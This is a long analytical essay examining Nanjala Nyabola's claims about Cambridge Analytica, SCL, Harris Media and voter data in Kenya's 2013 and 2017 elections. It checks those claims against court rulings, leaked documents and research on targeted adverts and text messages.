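# Nanjala Nyabola on Cambridge Analytica, data and Kenya's 2013 and 2017 elections

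## Nyabola's account and the two elections

Nanjala Nyabola is a Kenyan writer and political analyst based in Nairobi who works on technology, media and society. She argues that foreign consultants damaged Kenya's 2013 and 2017 elections by using Kenyans' personal data to try to influence voters, and that Kenyan law left them free to do so. The best known of these consultants is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy and data firm that closed in 2018. It was an offshoot of SCL Group, a British company that had run campaigns abroad before Cambridge Analytica existed. According to Nyabola, the consultants worked for Uhuru Kenyatta, whom the electoral commission declared president in both years. Kenyatta's camp, Jubilee, was an alliance of parties in 2013 and a single party by 2017.

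### A collision

Nyabola makes her full case in *Digital Democracy, Analogue Politics* (2018), a book about the decade between Kenya's disputed elections of 2007 and 2017. The most relevant chapters are chapter 8, "Politics, predators and profit: ethnicity, hate speech and digital colonialism", and chapter 9, "2017: the most expensive election". She uses "digital colonialism" to describe foreign firms profiting from a country's data and politics without answering for the harm. She also cites some estimates that the August 2017 vote cost $28 per head, a record for Africa. Two essays for Al Jazeera followed, in March 2018 and January 2020.

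In *Digital Democracy, Analogue Politics*, an interview at the Institute of Development Studies in Britain, Tony Roberts asked Nyabola for her book's main message. She said it is about a collision between two Kenyas. One is the country of mobile money, where transactions in 2016 were, by her estimate, equal to a third of GDP. The other is a political class that profits from corruption and managed elections and wants things to stay as they are. People organise online and make some gains, then politicians learn to use the same tools to stay in power. On this view, more technology need not mean more democracy, since the people who buy and run the technology may not want the changes it is supposed to bring.

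Nyabola gives considerable space to the real gains Kenyans made through digital platforms. Her favourite example is We Are 52%, which began as a hashtag and grew into meetings and lobbying over the constitutional rule that no more than two thirds of an elected body may be of one gender. During the violence of 2017, activists used WhatsApp to document police going from door to door, which made the raids impossible to deny. deSouza, who reviewed the book for the London School of Economics, highlights the Kenyans on Twitter who photographed results at polling stations and compared them with the broadcast totals. She also notes Nyabola's point that platforms designed elsewhere do not account for Kenyan ethnicity, which let people gather across ethnic lines. But Green (2019), in *Book Review*, quotes Nyabola's verdict that social media "both reinforced and undermined ethnic identities".

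Green reports that 12 million Kenyans use WhatsApp, 7.1 million use Facebook and 1 million use Twitter, in a country that deSouza puts at around 50 million people. The online political conversation is also largely middle-class. The small number of users limits both the activists' reach and what a consultant could have done through Facebook alone. Green considers the book broadly optimistic, but Nyabola chose the word "apprehensive" when Roberts asked her.

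### From the violence of 2007–08 to the 2013 result

In December 2007 President Mwai Kibaki stood for re-election against Raila Odinga, the main opposition leader, and officially won by about 232,000 votes. Observers saw ballot-stuffing on both sides. In one constituency that favoured Kibaki, turnout reached 115 percent. An official inquiry led by the South African judge Johann Kriegler later concluded that nobody could establish the true result.

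More than 1,000 people died in the violence that followed and over 600,000 had to leave their homes, according to *Election Technology in Kenya*, a history by the British privacy charity Privacy International. The charity's *Voter Profiling in the 2017 Kenyan Election* gives a death toll of at least 1,100. Both figures cover the whole post-election crisis, and the second is more precise.

In December 2010 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for crimes against humanity and other grave crimes, brought cases against six Kenyans, including Kenyatta and William Ruto, over the violence. The two had campaigned on opposite sides in 2007, Kenyatta for Kibaki and Ruto for Odinga. In 2013 they ran together, Kenyatta for president and Ruto for deputy, with the cases still open. Neither case reached a verdict. The prosecutor withdrew the charges against Kenyatta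 in December 2014, and the judges ended Ruto's trial in April 2016.

In response to the disputed 2007 election, Kenya adopted a new constitution in 2010 and in 2011 set up the Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission (IEBC), which registers voters and runs elections. The IEBC built a new voter register that linked people's names, identity details and polling stations to their fingerprints. According to Nyabola, techno-optimists thought machines could restore the trust that politicians had lost.

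The election technology worked poorly in 2013. Laptops for identifying voters ran out of battery in schools that had no power sockets, and clerks went back to the printed register. Phones meant for sending in results failed because of forgotten PINs and poor signal. The central servers stopped working after about 17,000 of 33,000 polling stations had reported, and the IEBC had to wait for the paper forms.

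After six days the electoral commission (IEBC) declared Kenyatta the winner with 50.07 percent of the vote, about 8,000 votes above the half that a candidate needs to avoid a second round. His lead over Odinga was much wider. Odinga alleged fraud and petitioned the Supreme Court of Kenya for a new election in *Raila Odinga Vs IEBC 3 Others* (2013). After a recount at 22 polling stations, the judges let the result stand on 30 March 2013.

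### August 2017 and the annulment

The IEBC bought new tablets for the 2017 election. Voters still marked paper ballots, and officials still counted them by hand. The tablet checked each voter's fingerprint before the vote. After the count, the presiding officer typed in the totals and was meant to send them with an image of the signed result sheet, Form 34A. A recent amendment to the election law required officials to send the results electronically, to guard against anyone altering the numbers on the way to Nairobi.

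Chris Msando, the IEBC's technology chief, was tortured and murdered days before the vote. The opposition alleged that he had refused to give up a password needed to rig the election. The allegation suggests a motive but does not establish who killed him. The killing nevertheless affected what people later believed about the servers.

Kenyans voted on 8 August 2017. Three days later the IEBC declared Kenyatta re-elected with 8,203,290 votes to Odinga's 6,762,224, a lead of about 1.44 million. *The Post Election Evaluation Report* (IEBC, 2018) puts turnout at 78 percent, down from 86 percent in 2013. Nyabola watched the running totals on screen, where the count of rejected ballots reached 400,454. The final count was about 81,000. In court the IEBC dismissed the on-screen numbers as "statistics".

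Odinga petitioned again, and on 1 September the Supreme Court of Kenya annulled the presidential election by four votes to two and ordered a new one within 60 days. (Privacy International's history gives the vote as six to two, but only six judges sat.) In its short ruling, *Odinga & another v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission & 2 others* (2017), the court found that the IEBC had broken the constitution and the election law, chiefly in the transmission of results, and that this had undermined the integrity of the whole election.

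The Supreme Court of Kenya gave its detailed reasons on 20 September in *Presidential Petition No. 1 of 2017* (2017). One of the two main reasons was that the IEBC had declared a winner without holding all the Forms 34A. A week after the vote, it admitted that it still lacked authentic forms from 5,015 polling stations, representing up to 3.5 million votes. The IEBC blamed missing mobile coverage. The majority did not accept this, reasoning that the IEBC must have known where coverage was weak and that its officers could have driven to a signal within hours.

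The other was the servers. The judges had ordered the IEBC to give the petitioners read-only access, but it failed to open the logs that could have shown whether there was a hack. The majority held this against the IEBC and accepted that someone had broken into the system and interfered with the data, or that IEBC officials had done so themselves, or that the IEBC had bungled the transmission and would not admit it. They did not decide which. Green's summary, that the court acted "because of blatant interference in the electronic voting system", is therefore more definite than the judgment. It is also wrong about the voting, which was on paper. The IEBC says that safe access needed experts abroad and took longer than the 48 hours allowed.

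The dissenters thought this was the wrong test. Justice Njoki Ndung'u pointed out that nobody had seriously challenged the counts at the polling stations, where voters had made their choice, and asked how a fault in sending the numbers could overturn that choice. According to a summary by the Carter Center (2017), an American group that observed the election, the majority replied that an election is a process and that numbers alone cannot define it.

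The annulment is limited evidence for Nyabola's argument about consultants. Odinga had also accused Kenyatta of intimidation, improper influence over voters and unlawful advertising, but the court found no evidence of misconduct by Kenyatta. It condemned a Kenyan public body's handling of the results, and a campaign could have profiled every voter in the country without affecting a single Form 34A. The ruling does support the book's wider thesis about costly technology controlled by an institution that would not let outsiders check it.

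### The October rerun

The IEBC set the new vote for 26 October. In the weeks before it, Roselyn Akombe, a commissioner, resigned and left the country after death threats. The IEBC's chairman, Wafula Chebukati, then said that he could not guarantee a credible election. Odinga's coalition had demanded changes of staff and suppliers, which the IEBC declined to make. Odinga withdrew and told his supporters to stay at home.

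Kenyatta won 7,483,895 of 7,616,217 valid votes, or 98 percent. The Supreme Court of Kenya's *Mwau & 2 others v Independent Electoral & Boundaries Commission* (2017) records that violence prevented the election in 25 constituencies. The court upheld this second result.

Published turnout figures for the rerun range from under 34 percent to 48 percent. The soundest is 39 percent, from *Rift Valley voters drop by a quarter, October poll data shows* in the Kenyan newspaper Nation, because the article shows its calculation, dividing 7,653,930 ballots, including spoiled ones, by 19,611,423 registered voters. Nation's *IEBC gazettes Uhuru Kenyatta's election win* gives 38.84 percent, which leaves out the spoiled ballots. Nairobi News' *Uhuru declared winner of disputed election* gives 42.36 percent because it counts only the constituencies that voted. The IEBC's later evaluation gives 38.4 percent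 and Nyabola 37.99 percent, close enough not to affect her point. The outliers are Chebukati's early estimate of 48 percent, which Business Today reported, and the "under 34%" in *Kenya*, by Tactical Tech, a Berlin group that studies data in politics. A turnout under 34 percent would mean about a million fewer ballots than the IEBC counted.

Turnout varied widely by region. It was 82 percent in Central Kenya, Kenyatta's home region, and 9 percent in Western, while hardly anyone voted in Odinga's stronghold around Lake Victoria.

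Purdon's *A Very Secret Ballot* gives a death toll of at least 33 for 2017. This minimum covers both the annulled vote and the rerun, so it will not match counts for one city or for only the days after the August result. The toll was far lower than in 2007–08, but many voters had lived through that earlier violence, and a campaign that played on fear of its return drew on their experience. This is why Nyabola considers whether manipulation in Kenya could lead to deaths, as well as how it affects who wins.

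### The argument about data

Nyabola objects to what the consultants did before anyone voted. She says firms gathered data on Kenyans, used it to shape messages, and divided the audience by showing different people different things, and that no rules governed this work.

Nyabola told Roberts that political parties had paid for information harvested from social media users through games and surveys that looked harmless, and for tracking of how people reacted to news. The most ambitious use of such data is psychographic profiling, which infers people's personality traits in order to choose messages for them. A firm might guess from someone's online habits that they are anxious and send them a warning, but send a more easygoing neighbour a promise. Nyabola adds that the tactics Cambridge Analytica used in the Brexit referendum and the American election of 2016 were first tested in Kenya, Nigeria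 and South Africa. Kenya's 2013 campaign was early enough for this to be possible, but the timing does not show that the firm used the same method in each place, or that it had a working method to test.

Nyabola's main example of message shaping is The Real Raila, a 2017 online campaign that predicted chaos under Odinga. Privacy International's *Business As Usual?* traces it to Harris Media, an American company, not to Cambridge Analytica. Nyabola also gives an example of a "smokescreen". As awkward questions about the August vote mounted, Kenyan social media filled with pictures of a man in the voting queue eating githeri, a dish of maize and beans, from a bag. He later received a national honour. She sees this as the government changing the subject, but in the interview she offers no evidence that officials started or encouraged the craze, which may have spread simply because people found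 it funny.

Nyabola cares most about the division of the audience. Microtargeting means using personal data to send different political messages to different small groups. On Facebook, the pages people like and the advertisements they click on help determine which messages reach them, and people outside the chosen group may never know that a message exists. Nyabola objects that citizens can argue about what a fact means only if they have all been given it. Voters who are "not reading from the same script" cannot debate, and each side grows surer that it is right.

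Nyabola compares microtargeting to the local-language radio stations that broadcast hate speech for years before the 2007 election, when the regulator could not monitor so many broadcasts in so many languages. The comparison is good, but it complicates her case. Radio split Kenyans into separate audiences without using personal data, so the fact that they were divided in 2017 does not by itself show that microtargeting divided them. Showing that would require knowing what effect the data added.

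Kenya had no general data protection law limiting how personal data could be collected, used and shared during either election. Shortly after the rerun, Global Voices' *Data and Democracy* (2017) asked what it meant for a governing party to pass the data of millions of citizens to a private company. Kenya passed a data protection law in 2019, and the Carnegie Endowment (2022) lists voter registration, party recruitment and campaigning among the activities the law covers. In the interview, Nyabola went beyond privacy and asked who could tell a Western company that it was culpable if its work on an election abroad led to someone's death.

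## What Cambridge Analytica did for Kenyatta's campaigns

SCL Group approached Odinga first. The Standard's *How Raila's party dismissed Cambridge Analytica in 2012* reports that SCL drew up a plan in 2012 to win his party the presidency. Odinga's aides turned the company away because they thought they had already won, according to The Standard's *Revealed Uhuru's poll file secrets*. SCL then went to Kenyatta.

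Both articles draw on internal SCL documents that a Twitter account called HindsightFiles began leaking on 1 January 2020. The documents came from the hard drive of Brittany Kaiser, a former senior employee. Privacy International's *The Hindsight Files 2020* (2020) dates them to between 2014 and 2018, so much of what they contain about the 2013 campaign is the company describing its own past work, often while trying to sell more of it.

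### The 2013 campaign

Kenyatta launched The National Alliance, the forerunner of Jubilee, on 20 May 2012. According to Nation's *How Jubilee reaped poll wins from ties with Cambridge Analytica* (2020), the company carried out 47,000 interviews across all of Kenya's counties in the months before the launch, asking about the economy, trust in political leaders and the International Criminal Court. But The Standard, using the same leak, says Kenyatta's camp accepted the company's proposal only around the middle of 2012. The survey could have shaped the party from the start only if it came before the launch.

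The company described its work in a case study on its website, now deleted. It said the survey had let it build a strategy around voters' need for jobs and fear of tribal violence. In a passage that Global Voices quotes, it called young people "an underutilized party asset". It also took credit for a social media campaign that won Kenyatta a large and active online following.

The Elephant, a Kenyan magazine, pointed out in July 2017 that everyone already knew young voters would be critical and that the main parties were already using social media. It also recalled that Odinga's lead in the polls had shrunk from between 12 and 20 points a year before the vote to one or two by mid-February 2013. The company's work may have helped Kenyatta narrow the gap, but he had also joined forces with Ruto in that time.

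The broadest claims come from Mark Turnbull, who ran Cambridge Analytica's political division outside the United States. In March 2018 Britain's Channel 4 News broadcast secret recordings of him talking to undercover reporters. Turnbull told them that the company had rebranded Kenyatta's party twice, written its manifesto and the speeches, and run two rounds of 50,000 surveys. He said it had handled "just about every element of his campaign".

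Nation reports that Turnbull took up his post only in mid-2016, so his account of 2013 is probably second-hand. The leak contains a similar claim from Harris Macleod, a communications manager. In December 2014 Macleod told Kaiser that "it seems like" the company had done the whole campaign, from the research to the T-shirts, and could offer the same in Ethiopia. Macleod had looked this up and was helping to prepare a sales pitch. The two accounts agree, but both came from inside the company, and neither man was clearly describing his own work.

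Nyabola sometimes accepts Cambridge Analytica's boasts as fact. In her March 2018 Al Jazeera essay, *Politics in the digital age*, she says the firm twice built Kenya's ruling party "in a London boardroom". Her more careful statement earlier in the essay, that nobody yet knows exactly what the firm did in Kenya beyond public relations, fits the evidence better.

### What 47,000 interviews can buy

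The survey is the best-supported part of the 2013 work, and it was much larger than an ordinary national poll. Afrobarometer (2022), an African research network, describes one such poll from late 2014 that covered 2,397 Kenyan adults and had a margin of error of about two percentage points.

With simple random sampling, where every adult has the same chance of selection, a survey of 2,000 people has a margin of error of at most about ±2 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. Interviewing 47,000 people reduces that to about ±0.5 points. A campaign that only wanted national estimates would have little reason to pay for the extra 45,000 interviews.

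The larger survey gives more precise results for each county. Kenya has 47 counties, so an even split gives 1,000 interviews in each, with a margin of about ±3 points. A poll of 2,000 would reach only about 43 people per county, with a margin of about ±15 points. Suppose 55 percent of people in one county name jobs as their main worry, and 45 percent do in another. The large survey would easily detect that difference, but in the small one it could be due to chance. If half of the 1,000 people interviewed in a county were young, the campaign could also study them separately, with a margin of about ±4.4 points.

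Real surveys are less precise than this because interviewers usually visit clusters of households, and neighbours tend to resemble one another. Outsiders also cannot check how the company chose its sample. Nyabola describes the survey as covering 47,000 households. In her second Al Jazeera essay, *Cambridge Analytica and the End of Elections* (Nyabola, 2020), she complains that the survey's methods and results belong to a private company abroad.

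A survey like this describes groups. Kenyatta's campaign could learn from it that young people in a certain county worried about work, but nothing about a particular voter who had not taken part. Even a round of 50,000 people would have reached only about one in 390 of the voters registered in 2017. Nyabola thinks the advantage was still almost impossible to overcome, because the same party could make every major media outlet repeat its message. But much of that advantage comes from the party's power over the media.

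### A British firm and a message against foreign interference

Kenyatta and Ruto's 2013 campaign presented the charges against them at the International Criminal Court as a Western plot against African leaders. In Al Jazeera, Nyabola points out that even as the party campaigned against neo-colonial interference, it was "paying a British company to package and propagate that message". She adds that the message drew attention away from the victims of the 2007–08 violence.

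The British company most closely tied to this message is BTP Advisers, a London public relations agency. Privacy International reports that BTP claimed credit for building scepticism about the court in Kenya. African Arguments (2020) credits both BTP and Cambridge Analytica. SCL's interviewers asked about the court, so its research may have informed the message, but what they learned has never been made public. Nyabola's point holds whichever firm wrote the message, but it is weaker as evidence about Cambridge Analytica in particular.

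### The plan for 2017

In 2015 the company sent Kenyatta's camp a proposal called "The Path to 2017". It proposed another national survey to guide the party's decisions on branding, candidates and where to build infrastructure, followed by an audit of the party's organisation. The survey would also help decide whether Jubilee should stay a coalition or become one party, as it later did. The company ran a survey on security, governance and other topics from early 2016, according to The Standard.

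The plan also included membership cards and a database of supporters, which would have provided more than knowledge of groups. Jubilee sold smart cards for 20 shillings each. Olick (2020) reports in *Why Uhuru's Jubilee could have paid Cambridge Analytica 300 million in 2017* that the party meant to use them in its primaries but dropped the idea after some would-be candidates bought up all the cards in certain regions. It is unclear whether the company ever built the database behind the cards.

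The digital strategy, which later made Cambridge Analytica famous, was the vaguest part of its Kenyan pitch. In one draft, that section held only a row of seven Xs. Nyabola thinks the writer meant to fill it in after understanding it better. She concludes that the company sold "pretty basic social science research" for a great deal of money, with the digital work added on. The Xs may also have been an ordinary placeholder for a colleague's text. But a secret digital method is unlikely to have been central to a pitch that could circulate without it.

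Evidence from outside the company's sales material supports some of the claims about its 2017 work. Privacy International's *Further questions on Cambridge Analytica's involvement in the 2017 Kenyan Elections* cites unnamed sources who confirmed that the firm was gathering survey data for Jubilee and managing the president's image. The best witness is Alexandra Phillips, later a British member of the European Parliament, who said in a 2017 recording that she had written Kenyatta's speeches and trained his press team while working for Cambridge Analytica. She had orders to tell anyone who asked that she was an air hostess. Nation's *Agent in Jubilee's 2017 Jubilee poll victory opens up* reports that she denied all this to Channel 4 until the recording surfaced. She then said she had been a freelance speechwriter working for SCL.

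Jubilee also changed its story. In May 2017, officials at State House, the president's office, denied the first reports of a contract. After the Channel 4 broadcast, the party's vice-chairman, David Murathe, said that SCL's people "were basically branding and all that but not directly" (Africanews, *Kenya's ruling party says it hired Cambridge Analytica affiliate for branding*, 2018). Raphael Tuju, the party's secretary general, later said that candidates win elections and consultants take the credit to get their next job. Tuju had an interest in playing down the firm's role, but the leaked sales emails support his claim about consultants.

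Five days before the August vote, Cambridge Analytica told the BBC that it was doing no negative advertising in Kenya and had never advocated exploiting ethnic divisions. It also said that it was not compiling profiles of individual Kenyan voters and that collecting data on the American scale was impossible there (Bright 2017, *After Trump, "big data" firm Cambridge Analytica is now working in Kenya*). The denial about profiles fits what the surveys could do, although the firm's proposal had included a database of individual supporters. The denial about ethnic divisions is harder to reconcile with a case study that listed fear of tribal violence as a basis for strategy. It is unclear from the case study whether the campaign was meant to address that fear by promising peace or to make it worse. The best-known attack adverts of 2017 came from Harris Media.

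A purported internal Cambridge Analytica memo has no value as evidence of the firm's work in Kenya. Opposition bloggers published it in autumn 2017, and it described plans to make Odinga's supporters and members of the Luo ethnic group look violent. The firm called it a complete fabrication, and Global Voices treats it as false.

Nyabola (2018) recounts in *In Kenya, Election Manipulation Is a Matter of Life and Death* that Odinga's opposition coalition had also hired a foreign data firm, the American company Aristotle. Kenyan authorities arrested its chief executive, John Aristotle Phillips, and deported him shortly before the August vote. He said that government agents had driven him around Nairobi for three hours and made him watch videos of torture. The company described its work as standard analytics and public relations, similar to how Jubilee described SCL's.

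### How much Jubilee paid

The published sums mix payments, proposals and rumours. The dollar equivalents below use Nation's rate of 100 Kenyan shillings to the dollar.

| Sum | What it refers to | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| $1.25m | Paid under a $1.3m contract, December 2015 to April 2016 | Nyabola, from the leak |
| 222.6m shillings (about $2.2m) | Proposed budget for surveys, party organisation, cards and database | Olick, from the leak |
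| 328m shillings (about $3.3m) | Price in a proposal for 2017 | Nation, from the leak |
| $3.9m | Budget in the first version of the 2017 proposal | Nyabola, from the leak |
| About $6m | Total for the 2017 campaign | Nyabola, from press reports |

Only the first amount appears in the leaked documents as a payment by Jubilee. Olick's article also mentions 5.5 million shillings a month for communications. Eleven months of that would bring the total to about 283 million shillings, a little below the 300 million in the headline.

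The $6m figure is less well supported than its repetition suggests. The Star, a Kenyan newspaper, reported the contract on 10 May 2017. The next day Africa Confidential's *Cyberwar goes to the polls* (2017) covered it without giving a sum. The earliest traceable mention of $6m is in Privacy International's article on voter profiling, which refers to "a reported 6 million USD" for a three-month project without identifying who reported it. A copy on the mailing list of KICTANet (2017), a Kenyan technology policy network, shows that the figure was circulating by 10 June. The BBC then credited the figure to Privacy International, as did Nyabola in 2018. By 2020 she was attributing it to "press reports".

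Phillips may offer separate support. On the 2017 recording she put the contract at £300,000 a month, adding up to around $6m. She was in a position to know the price, though she may have been repeating a number she had read. Reaching that total would take about 15 months, which could fit a contract running from 2016 but rules out both a three-month project and the "10 days' work" that Nyabola accepted when Roberts suggested it in their interview. If $6m is right, Jubilee paid about as much as Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, which spent $5.9m on Cambridge Analytica according to the Campaign Legal Center (2020), an American watchdog.

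Nyabola puts the cost of the whole 2017 election at $500m, or just over $25 per voter. Six million dollars is 1.2 percent of that. But African Arguments gives $25 per voter as the electoral commission's spending, so the $500m looks like the public cost of holding the vote. Jubilee's total campaign spending would be a better comparison, but no reliable figure exists. Nyabola has cited a local estimate of $5m for a presidential candidate's entire campaign, which is hard to reconcile with local reports, cited by African Arguments, that it takes at least $6m to become a county governor.

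### Did the firm test its methods in Kenya?

Nyabola's claim that Cambridge Analytica first tried out its Brexit and Trump tactics in Africa has spread widely. The Conversation's *How the Nigerian and Kenyan media handled Cambridge Analytica* repeats it but acknowledges that exactly what the firm did in Kenya is unclear.

Cambridge Analytica was created in December 2013, according to *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), a complaint by the FTC, the American consumer protection regulator. African Arguments gives the date as 31 December 2013 but wrongly places it two months before Kenya's 2013 election. Kenyans had voted almost ten months earlier, on 4 March. The 2013 work was therefore done by SCL, which later advertised it under the Cambridge Analytica name.

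SCL acquired the Facebook method later still, so it could not have tested it in Kenya in 2013. In late 2013 or early 2014, SCL learned that researchers at Cambridge University could predict personality from the pages people liked on Facebook. In June 2014 it signed a contract with a company owned by one academic there, Aleksandr Kogan. That summer Americans received a few dollars each to answer a survey and let Kogan's app collect their Facebook data. The app also collected data on their friends without the friends' consent. Kogan used the survey answers to train a model linking likes to personality, applied it to the friends, and matched the results to American voter records.

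The Brexit half of the claim is weaker. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), concluded after a three-year investigation that Cambridge Analytica had no role in the referendum campaign beyond early enquiries involving analysis of UK Independence Party membership data. The Facebook data that Kogan passed to SCL covered American voters, so they could not have been used in Britain. Nyabola quotes a 2016 email in which Turnbull says the company advised the Brexit campaign. She allows that this may have been untrue and takes it as a sign of a culture of deceit. If Turnbull's statement was untrue, it is also a reason to doubt what he said about Kenya.

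A narrower version of Nyabola's claim is plausible. SCL ran a very large survey in Kenya to identify people's hopes and fears, created messages for particular groups, and later used its work there to advertise itself to other politicians. That experience may have been useful in America. But surveys and group messages are ordinary campaign work, and the 2016 US campaign could as easily have influenced the digital part of the 2017 Kenyan one. Nigeria fits Nyabola's claim better, because the firm worked on a campaign of frightening adverts against Muhammadu Buhari there in 2015, after it had the Facebook data and before Trump's election.

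No Kenyan Facebook data are known to have reached Kenyatta's campaigns. Kogan's app may have collected some. Facebook estimated that the app gathered data on up to 87 million people worldwide, and in April 2018 Kenyan users gained access to a tool for checking whether they were among them. Techpoint Africa's *271,000 Nigerians were affected by the Cambridge Analytica data breach* gives a figure for Nigeria, but no equivalent figure for Kenya is known. The ICO traced about 30 million profiles of American voters to SCL, and its final letter does not mention Kenya. The ICO also found that SCL mostly used ordinary, freely available software, and that some SCL staff doubted the accuracy of the company's predictions.

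## How voter data and targeted messages were used in 2017, and with what effect

In 2017, data-driven campaigns reached Kenyans mainly through paid online adverts and text messages. The adverts became famous, but researchers know far more about the personal data used for the texts.

### The Real Raila and Uhuru for Us

In the months before the August vote, adverts for two anonymous campaigns appeared above Google's results for dozens of election-related searches, and on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The Real Raila attacked Odinga, while Uhuru for Us praised Kenyatta's record. A Real Raila video from 24 July depicts life under an Odinga presidency, with a small figure running in panic past burning houses. The campaign also claimed his government would "remove whole tribes". The stated authors were "young Kenyans" and "concerned Kenyans for peace".

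Privacy International's *Texas Media Company Hired By Trump Created Kenyan President's Viral 'Anonymous' Attack* (2017) traces both campaigns to Harris Media, an agency in Austin, Texas. The Real Raila website had the same internet address as Harris Media's website and those of more than 30 American conservative campaigns. This is weak evidence on its own, since unrelated websites can share a server. But The Real Raila also shared a Google Analytics tag, a piece of code that collects data on a site's visitors, with known Harris Media campaigns. Three of the agency's employees had worked on the site. The Uhuru for Us Twitter account appeared to use a Harris Media email address, and its first follower was Kenyatta's digital media strategist.

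Harris Media did not answer the charity's questions. Jubilee's Raphael Tuju said he knew nothing about The Real Raila site, and the German broadcaster DW reports that the party denied using the agency. There is strong technical evidence that Harris Media made the adverts, but the evidence that Kenyatta's campaign paid for them is thinner and rests largely on two unnamed sources who said senior staff had talked about working for him.

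To advertise on Google, a campaign chooses search terms and bids to appear above the results when someone searches for them. At one point, people who searched for "Kenyan election date" got an inflammatory video as their top result, which Privacy International says had started as a paid advert. This kind of advertising can work without a personal profile because it responds to the search itself. By 2015 Google also let advertisers upload email addresses to reach particular people, but nobody has shown that Harris Media did this in Kenya.

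Facebook's "lookalike audiences" depend much more on personal data. The advertiser gives Facebook a list of people, such as party members' phone numbers or visitors to its website. Facebook finds their accounts, works out which interests and characteristics they share, and builds a new list of users who resemble them. A party could start with its own members and reach strangers who were likely to sympathise, without learning their names. Harris Media reportedly used this tool for Germany's far-right AfD to send anti-immigrant messages to mothers, business owners and working-class people.

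Privacy International could not establish whether Harris Media used lookalike audiences in Kenya, what data it had, or whether it chose audiences by ethnic group. Nyabola was more definite, telling Roberts that the Real Raila messages went to "people who checked off certain criteria", but she did not say what the criteria were or how she knew.

Privacy International does not allege that Cambridge Analytica made the adverts, though many Kenyans assumed it had. Cambridge Analytica denied any relationship with Harris Media. Both firms had worked for Donald Trump and Ted Cruz, and Turnbull told Channel 4's undercover reporters that his company might have to sign a contract under another name. He was talking about possible work for a new client, so the remark is not evidence that Cambridge Analytica hired Harris Media. Privacy International did find that at least three Cambridge Analytica employees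 managed Jubilee's website, and that two could still log in as late as October 2017.

### From the voter register to a text message

The main study of the texts is *Biometric Technology, Elections, and Privacy* (2018), by Muthuri, Karanja and colleagues at CIPIT, the technology law centre of Strathmore University in Nairobi. They found that both political camps had used names and voting locations of the kind held in the register to target voters, but found no use of fingerprint data.

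When voters registered, the IEBC collected their phone numbers along with their names, identity details and fingerprints. It offered a reduced version of the register for sale, with each voter's name, electoral area and the first and last two digits of their identity number. Voters could not opt out because, the IEBC said, changing the software would cost too much. Anyone with a person's full identity number could also look up their name and polling station online or by text message. Tactical Tech warns that a computer program could easily have copied entries from the website in bulk.

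A campaign could use these records to text likely supporters and tell them where to vote. Kenyan names often indicate a person's ethnic group, which is a rough guide to how they will vote, so the campaign could first sort the register into likely supporters and opponents. It could then get phone numbers, perhaps from party membership records or from the unlicensed traders who sell contact lists to politicians, and match them to the register by name or identity number.

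It is unclear where the phone numbers came from. The IEBC said it kept the numbers it collected for internal use, and the mobile operator Safaricom said it did not share subscribers' data with bulk-texting companies. One of those companies, speaking anonymously, said politicians supplied the numbers and it did not ask about their source. Muthuri and colleagues think rogue IEBC officials may have leaked data, because the texts included voting locations that, they say, only the IEBC held. But a campaign could have bought the locations or looked them up, so the texts do not prove a leak.

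The researchers also surveyed law students online, and 228 respondents had received unsolicited political texts. Of these, 99 percent had not subscribed to any political messaging service and only 4 percent had given a politician their number. Seventy percent said the texts correctly identified where they were registered to vote. One recipient, who did not live in the area where they voted, wondered how a candidate had found them. Thirty people sent screenshots, which helped the researchers check the answers.

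The survey shows that personalised texts reached voters in many parts of the country, but not how common they were. The respondents were registered in 35 of Kenya's 47 counties, but law students are unlikely to be typical Kenyans, and people annoyed by the texts had more reason to take part. Muthuri and colleagues do not report how many people answered in total, so readers cannot calculate what share received texts. They also write that 74 percent of Kenyans oppose such messages, but the figure describes only their respondents, who had answered a question that called the texts "spam". The questionnaire covered candidates for every office down to the county assemblies, so many of the texts may not have concerned Kenyatta or Odinga.

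Campaigns could also use the register to find people who were missing from it. *The Politics of Data Privacy and Elections in KE* (Karanja, 2017) quotes a report in The Standard that someone had checked identity numbers from areas thought to favour Jubilee against the voter register. Chiefs, the local government administrators, then received the mobile numbers of residents who had not registered. An official in Nyeri, in Kenyatta's home region, confirmed that chiefs there had received such data from the registrar of persons, and said he saw nothing wrong with it because nobody was forcing people to register. One respondent to the CIPIT survey, who had always lived in Nairobi, described a call from someone claiming to be from the chief's office in their family's home area.

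Muthuri and colleagues place this practice mainly before the October rerun, but the newspaper report they cite is from February 2017, which better fits the registration drive for the August vote. The Star (2016) reports that Odinga also set up a unit for identity cards and voter registration, with a call centre, to sign up more people in his strongholds. There is no sign that he also had the help of chiefs and access to the state's identity records, as in Nyeri.

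Registration drives may have won more votes than the adverts. A drive only has to get a candidate's existing supporters to register and turn out, whereas an attack advert has to change people's minds or discourage them from voting. Kitili, Theuri and Badbess (2023), in *Contextualising Political Advertising Policy to Political Micro-Targeting in Kenyan Elections*, note evidence that data-driven campaigning is far better at mobilising supporters than at changing people's views. But nobody has published how many voters the chiefs added to the register.

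Nyabola also worries about who else holds the register. In her 2018 essay on election manipulation, she says, without giving a source, that OT-Morpho, the French company that handled digital parts of the 2017 election, keeps a copy as its own property. The IEBC told Muthuri and colleagues that its biometric software supplier grants the rights to view the data but cannot alter the data. That gives the supplier a say over access, but this does not show that OT-Morpho kept a copy. There is no evidence that any campaign obtained data from the company.

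### Did voters see different messages?

Nyabola cites a friend's experience as evidence that voters no longer saw the same information. The friend, a well-educated, middle-class woman, feared that Odinga wanted to massacre her ethnic group, a belief she had formed entirely from things she had seen online. Nyabola says she saw none of that material until she looked for it as a researcher.

The story shows that two Kenyans from similar circles could see very different things, and one was frightened as a result. It cannot show that a campaign used personal data to choose what each of them saw, because the friend may have belonged to different WhatsApp groups, followed different pages or searched for different words. Grace Mutung'u, who studies internet governance, attributes much of The Real Raila's success to people spreading it on WhatsApp and social media. Tactical Tech adds that supporters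 often put people into political WhatsApp groups without asking them.

Gabrielle Lynch, Justin Willis and Nic Cheeseman, three British academics, tested for targeting by setting up several Facebook profiles with different backgrounds before the election and tracking the political adverts each one received. They reported in The Conversation in 2018 that they found no evidence that different voters were getting different messages. All the profiles received the same negative line about Odinga.

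This is better evidence than a single friend's experience, because the researchers could compare profiles they had deliberately made different. It counts against any simple scheme that sent one message to young women in Nairobi and another to older men in the west. But it could easily have missed more precise targeting, because an invented person would not appear on a party's list of phone numbers and would have little of the history that Facebook uses to find lookalikes.

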